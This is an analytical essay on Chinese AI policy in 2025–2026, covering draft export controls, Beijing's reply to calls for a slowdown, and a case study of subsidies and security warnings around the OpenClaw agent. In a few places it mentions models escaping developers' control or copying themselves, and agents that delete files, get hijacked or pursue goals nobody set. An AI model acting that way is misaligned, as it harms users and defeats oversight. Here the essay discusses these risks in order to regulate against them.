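The economy stayed weak. It grew by 4.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Q3 growth narrowly beats forecasts* (2026), and the government's target for the year was its lowest in decades. In October, retail sales were only 0.4 percent higher than a year earlier. Investment fell by 8.1 percent in the first ten months, according to The Straits Times' *China’s economy misses forecasts with across-the-board slowdown* (2026). Exports were the exception, partly because of global demand for AI electronics. Leaders therefore had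 a strong reason not to damage the AI industry.

Chinese leaders' confidence is harder to measure. Tang reports that in July 2026 the NDRC celebrated a Chinese-made cluster of 100,000 AI chips and more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese models. But officials have a duty to sound confident in public, and in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, Xi told the Politburo to face up to China's gaps in AI. Leaders may think China is strong in models but weak in chips.

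### What Beijing did after DeepSeek

Some of the first measures after R1 were restrictive. In March 2025 regulators adopted rules that require companies to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. The CAC also led a plan for digital identity cards that would give companies less information about their users and the government more. Officials told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, in case they revealed sensitive information. The rules on human-like services followed in 2026.

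But the government also made things easier for developers. It launched AI Plus, approved more services and promised sandboxes. In late November 2026 the National Data Administration proposed rules to help companies use data legally for AI training. Companies would still have to prevent their models from producing content that threatens national security or contradicts mainstream values, but those that had taken reasonable precautions could cite them to reduce or avoid legal liability, etnet reports.

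Under the draft of April 2023, each of the chatbot's 10,000 false answers a day would have been a violation, but under the proposed data rules the developer could argue that it had made a reasonable effort to prevent them. A company can meet that standard, although officials would have a lot of discretion over what counts as "reasonable".

Beijing tightened its rules on emotional chatbots, labels and researchers' travel while loosening those on data and industrial trials, so a simple prediction of either tightening or loosening would have been wrong. Singer and Sheehan could reasonably say that mixed signals led to mixed policy. But a theory that allows for mixed policy when signals are mixed is hard to disprove, and only three earlier periods support it.

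Another explanation is that regulators respond to new products as they spread. They regulated recommendation algorithms once hundreds of millions of people were using them, chatbots after ChatGPT, and human-like services after those became popular. The pressure to regulate recommendation algorithms began when the Party became angry with ByteDance's news apps in 2017, during the most permissive period. On this view, products largely determine what Beijing regulates, and leaders' confidence affects how strict the final rules are. This explanation fits the events of 2023 better than a simple cycle does.

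### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The government would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The bans would cover core technology from models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and from agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

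The restrictions would apply to some of the best-known commercial models. They would cover any model trained on "important data" that has at least two trillion parameters, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 does, or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. Officials define important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models with five to ten trillion parameters, so the size threshold will probably cover more models each year.

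The draft does not limit training or use inside China. Foreigners could also keep using these models over the internet, because the proposals do not cover access through APIs, which let one program use another, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need a licence to install a covered model in a foreign customer's data centre. MiniMax earns most of its money by selling access to its models abroad, so the rules would affect it less than a company that ships complete systems.

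The controls could still slow frontier development by hindering training abroad. Chinese laboratories use advanced Nvidia chips in other Asian countries, and sending a half-trained model to a foreign partner might count as an export. The Ministry of Commerce seems to have anticipated this, as it promised automatic licences for joint research with overseas resources and for computing centres that Chinese companies run abroad, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. A company only has to register to get an automatic licence, so any delay will depend largely on how quickly officials process registrations.

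The ministry justifies the controls partly on safety grounds, saying that criminals or other non-state groups could use some of the technologies to write malicious code and attack critical systems, and that AI must remain under human control. But the exemption for open-source technology weakens this argument, because a criminal could download a powerful open model, while a foreign bank would need a Chinese licence to install a closed version of it. The exemption makes more sense if the main aim is to keep valuable secrets in China, since a published model has no secrets left to protect.

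This commercial motive has a precedent. Beijing added algorithms to the same list in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. The draft also fits the theory that confidence leads to control, since a government that felt far behind would have little technology to protect. Chinese analysts told Global Times that the country used to rely on importing technology and now exports it as well.

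### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI development, which he said would require China's cooperation. He also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world and asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China.

Chinese officials and state media focused on the second part. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" the next day. A Foreign Ministry spokesman warned on 14 September that fearmongering and vicious competition would disrupt global AI governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). In the same article, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said it is unclear from Beijing's perspective what safety cooperation would look like while the United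 States restricts China's access to computing power.

Her point would hold even if Chinese leaders took the danger very seriously. Suppose both countries stop training for six months while American models are seven months ahead and American companies have many more chips. The lead is still seven months when training resumes, and the chip controls have been in force for another half-year. On those terms, China would have to accept second place in exchange for safety. Beijing would be more likely to agree if the deal also covered chips.

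Officials acknowledged the danger. The head of the Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers had been preparing for some of the same dangers Anthropic's researchers described. Later that month, Xi and Donald Trump agreed on a channel for discussing AI risks and communicating about accidents, according to *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* (2026) by the South Korean broadcaster SBS.

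Beijing's domestic policy did not slow down. On 16 October, the day of the draft export controls, the State Council asked officials to guard the "bottom line" of AI safety and to deepen AI Plus, according to Zaobao's *中国国常会* (2026). In November the NDRC's Wang called AI safety a global challenge and proposed that countries share information about security flaws, but he did not propose that anyone train fewer or smaller models.

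### How strong is the brake?

Chinese officials can stop a company faster than their counterparts in most democracies. They cancelled Ant's listing at the last minute, and in 2023 the CAC effectively kept large language models from wide release for eight months. A developer that ignores an informal request risks its next filing, its public contracts and perhaps its founder's freedom to travel.

The power to ban AI products can slow companies down even when regulators don't use it. Suppose a companion app costs 50 million yuan to build and would earn 60 million. If the company sees a 20 percent chance that regulators will ban the app before it earns anything, its expected revenue falls to 48 million yuan, and it drops the project. Lists of known interventions leave out projects dropped this way, so they probably understate the effect of Chinese regulation.

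Yet officials have mostly used these powers to control content, protect state secrets and discipline rich companies. In the crackdown they targeted a lender, an online marketplace, a taxi app and private tutors, but not laboratories training dangerous models. Chen reports that the safety benchmark authorities began building in July 2026 deals with problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. Sixteen Chinese companies have made safety commitments similar to those that companies worldwide made in Seoul in 2024, but keeping them is not a condition of getting a licence.

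Eight months without a public chatbot is the same delay whether officials feared superintelligence or chatbots mocking Xi. But the motive matters a great deal for safety, because developers spend the time fixing whatever the officials test.

The CAC could use its existing registry to check for other risks. Sheehan compares the registry to scaffolding because regulators can reuse it for each new set of rules. Officials already collect information about training data and require a self-assessment, so they could also ask whether a model can break into computer systems or copy itself. This would be quicker than building a new system, and developers already know the procedure.

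Even then, the check would come late, because a laboratory can train a model and let thousands of its own agents work with it for months before releasing anything to the public. If the model escaped its developers' control during that time, the company would not yet have filed any forms.

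## The OpenClaw episode of 2026: local subsidies and central warnings

In March 2026, several Chinese cities offered companies millions of yuan to work with OpenClaw, an AI agent that operates its user's computer. In the same week, state agencies and banks reportedly received notices warning them not to install it on office machines. The episode makes it possible to compare how the state promotes and restrains a single product.

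### What the agent does

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw as free, open-source software in November 2025, and OpenAI hired him in February 2026. Chinese users call it "the lobster", after its red logo, and call running it "raising lobsters".

OpenClaw needs a separate language model, which can come from OpenAI, Anthropic or a Chinese developer such as Moonshot. In the process that China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) describes, the user sends an instruction through a messaging app such as WeChat, and the model breaks it into steps. OpenClaw carries out the first step on the computer, for example by opening a web page or changing a file, and sends the result back to the model, which chooses the next step. The cycle can continue while the user is asleep.

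OpenClaw needs access to the user's files and messages to do useful work, so it can delete the wrong ones if it misunderstands an instruction. Attackers can also take over the agent. In People's Daily Online's *Chinese high-tech zone rolls out OpenClaw support policies*, Wang Liejun of the security company Qi-Anxin describes users who left the agent's control page open to the internet and kept the default password. An intruder who finds such a page can steal data and then attack a company's internal network.

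Officials outside China had similar concerns. In May, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore said in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) that such agents make people more productive but carry serious security risks.

### Promotion and warnings in the same week

MIIT's vulnerability database had already warned in February that OpenClaw could expose users to attacks if they kept the default settings or configured it badly. The program became a craze anyway, and officials responded in quick succession:

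- On Friday 6 March, Tencent held a free installation session in Shenzhen, which drew a large crowd, according to The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns*.
- On 7 March, Shenzhen's Longgang district published draft measures to support OpenClaw and "one-person companies", whose founders use AI to do the work of several people.
- On 9 March, the high-tech zone in Wuxi, a city in Jiangsu province, published a similar draft.
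- On 10 March, the national computer emergency team called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile", China Daily (2026) reported. On the same day, another Shenzhen district offered up to 20 million yuan for key AI agent projects, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026).
- On 11 March, MIIT's database issued "six dos and six don'ts" for users, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026), and Bloomberg reported the notices to state agencies and banks.
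- On 16 March, Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen, issued its own plan to support one-person AI companies, described in *18 measures to boost OPC!* (2026).
- On 22 March, the emergency team and an industry association published safety guidelines for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. Cui (2026), in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, presents them as help for people who want to use OpenClaw safely.

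At least seven local governments announced support for OpenClaw within days, according to The Decoder's *China pushes OpenClaw "one-person companies" with millions in AI agent subsidies*. CNA's *Chinese tech hubs promote OpenClaw AI agent despite security warnings* reports that Longgang and Wuxi presented their drafts as part of AI Plus.

The evidence for the notices comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Parashuraman, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, 2026). The notices reportedly went to government agencies and state-owned firms, including the largest banks, and some employees could not install OpenClaw even on personal phones that used the company network (The Star, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, 2026). Several organisations reportedly had to report existing installations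 for checks and possible removal (Bloomberg Law, *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies*, 2026).

Standards came after the warnings, when people had already been installing OpenClaw for weeks. On 10 March the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, said it would start trials of trustworthiness standards for AI agents late that month, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

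### Why reports gave different sums

Some press reports put Longgang's offer at 2 million yuan and others at 10 million. The draft, Longgang District Government's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*, includes both figures, for different kinds of support. A company could receive up to 2 million yuan for contributing important code or building certain applications. The 10 million yuan is the most the district would invest in a young one-person company in return for shares, so calling it a subsidy overstates how much the district would give away.

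Other local governments also advertised their largest figure, and these figures are hard to compare:

| Place | Largest sum (million yuan) | What it was for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longhua, Shenzhen | 20 | Key AI agent projects | Shenzhen Daily |
| Longgang, Shenzhen | 10 | Shares in a young one-person company | Longgang District Government |
| Hefei high-tech zone | 10 | Vouchers for computing power | China Securities Journal |
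| Changshu | 6 | One-person companies chosen for official talent programmes | Xinhua |
| Wuxi high-tech zone | 5 | Advances in robots and automated inspection | Cang |

The Hefei figure comes from China Securities Journal (2026), which also lists smaller vouchers for training data and models. Xinhua published the terms of the Changshu draft. Wuxi's top sum was available only for breakthroughs in fields such as robotics, according to *Wuxi High-Tech Zone launches supportive policies for OpenClaw project* (Cang, 2026).

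The smaller items mattered more to an ordinary company that wanted to use OpenClaw. Longgang proposed to pay up to 40 percent of the cost of buying or building a system, with a limit of 2 million yuan a year. Wuxi would pay 20 percent, but only if the company was first selected as a demonstration project. Longgang also offered a 30 percent subsidy on "lobster boxes", ready-to-use storage devices for running AI.

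The two drafts also differ on security. Wuxi's would require any OpenClaw installation to pass certification. It would also require cloud companies to give the agent only the permissions it needed, keep it out of sensitive folders and regularly practise defending against attacks. Longgang's draft has no security clause, though a company could probably count security work as part of the project and get some of the cost back.

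### What became of the drafts

Longgang left the starting date of its measures blank, and no adopted version appears to be public. The Longgang District Government's 2026 list of special funds, *龙岗区2026年区级财政专项资金清单目录*, includes general support for AI but no fund for OpenClaw or one-person companies. The list is undated and may be older than the draft, so it is only weak evidence that the scheme stalled. There is no independent evidence that Longgang or Wuxi paid any money under the March drafts.

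Companies may have received support through other programmes. When the Longgang district government answered comments on its general AI measures, it accepted a proposal to support open-source AI agent projects. But it refused to raise several subsidy limits, saying the budget was fixed. It also rejected a proposed reward for companies that brought other AI firms to the district, citing the Party leadership's ban on unlawful incentives. The central government's attempt to restrain competition between cities seems to have had some effect, even in a rich district eager to promote AI.

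Other local governments kept the idea of subsidies but tied them less closely to OpenClaw. A draft from Beijing's Dongcheng district, *东城区关于支持OPC高质量发展的若干措施*, would pay half of a one-person company's costs for computing power or models, up to 1 million yuan. It mentions AI agents in general and cites AI Plus. A subsidy of this kind can outlast the popularity of any one agent, because a company can switch to a better one and still qualify.

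### Leaks, deleted files and rising bills

OECD's *Widespread Security Incidents and Risks from OpenClaw AI Agent in China* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, lists data leaks, fraud and attackers taking control of users' systems. The summary is AI-generated and gives no number of victims. In a more specific case, the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 made a basic mistake while hurrying to release its own assistant based on OpenClaw. According to OECD's *Chinese AI Security Firm Leaks SSL Private Key in OpenClaw-Based Product* (2026), the company accidentally included a private encryption key in the installation package, which attackers could have used to intercept users' communications.

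By early April, people who had charged to install OpenClaw were charging to remove it or recover files it had deleted, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2026). The columnist attributed much of the excitement to fear of missing out.

By September, a Chinese technology outlet was calling OpenClaw a relic of the past. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) cites two main reasons: the program was hard to set up, and users had to pay for tokens, the units of text that model developers charge for. The United States now had more OpenClaw installations than China, whereas in the spring China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* had cited reports that China had more users.

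Tech Buzz China, a newsletter, estimates that OpenClaw uses 10 to 50 times as much computing power as an ordinary chat session because it checks for work every 30 minutes and carries out long chains of tasks. At the same token prices, someone whose chatbot use costs 10 yuan a month would pay 100 to 500 yuan for the agent. Free installation sessions don't reduce this bill. Longgang offered three months of free computing power, but only to newly arrived companies in approved communities, so a retiree who installed OpenClaw at Tencent's event would not have qualified.

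The warnings may also have discouraged some people, though Capelouto does not list them among the main causes. Others probably switched to a rival product. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance all released versions of OpenClaw or similar tools, some of which run in the cloud and are presumably easier to set up. Chinese interest in AI agents may therefore have declined less than OpenClaw use did.

### Did the subsidies create the rush?

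The subsidies cannot have started the craze, because Tencent's session took place a day before Longgang published its draft. They are also unlikely to have funded it, because none of the March drafts was in force when published and the excitement was already fading by early April. If local governments accelerated OpenClaw's spread that month, they did so by showing approval. Shares in Chinese cloud and computing companies jumped on 9 March, the day of Wuxi's announcement, but investors may have been reacting to the program's popularity rather than to the announcement.

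Local officials already had plans of their own before the craze, and they attached OpenClaw to them when it became famous. Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen Action Plan for Building a Pioneer AI OPC Entrepreneurship Ecosystem (2026-2027)* (2026) describes a city programme for one-person AI companies that took effect on 1 January. Longgang wrote its draft partly to carry out that programme, which explains how it could offer ten detailed measures so quickly.

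This is a weak case of acceleration. The rush would probably have happened even if the government had been indifferent, and official approval did not keep it going once people saw what the agent cost to run. The effect on companies could be larger if the district adopted the measure and paid, since a 40 percent subsidy would make many projects affordable.

### Protecting the state's own computers

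The restrictions fit a state that promotes general use while protecting itself. The reported notices covered office devices in government and state firms. Private companies and households mostly got advice, and the warnings and guidelines contained no instruction to cities to withdraw their subsidies. Guangdong issued its plan five days after Bloomberg reported the notices.

Self-protection only partly explains the restrictions. They also protected the public, because a leak at a state bank would hurt its customers. Officials still used AI agents in their own offices. Shenzhen's Futian district ran one nicknamed "Government Lobster" on the government's external network, with existing cloud security, according to Shenzhen Government Online. The authorities seem to have objected more to staff installing an agent without supervision than to the technology itself.

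Some cities also addressed security, so the contrast between reckless cities and a cautious centre is too simple. Wuxi published its security conditions after MIIT's February warning but before the national emergency team's alert. Changshu offered to pay for security certification of OpenClaw add-ons. Wuxi's certification, however, is for "domestic adaptation", which suggests a test of whether the software works with Chinese technology. Such a test might not catch an agent that deletes the wrong files.

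The central government could claim it corrected the excess quickly, since the alert came only three days after Longgang's draft. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China said Chinese regulators usually respond very fast to new technologies, but she told Bloomberg that AI agents were still spreading faster than regulators could react. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* attributes the regulators' response to a backlash from "lobster victims". That may explain the pressure in March, but not the February warning, which most users evidently ignored.

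MIIT's guidance was sensible. It told companies to test the agent before using it, keep it away from important production systems, record everything it does and have a person approve important operations. These steps would limit the damage from an intruder, and also from an agent that misunderstood its instructions or pursued a goal nobody had given it. Longgang could have made its 40 percent subsidy conditional on these steps, but its draft would have paid the same share to companies that took none of them.
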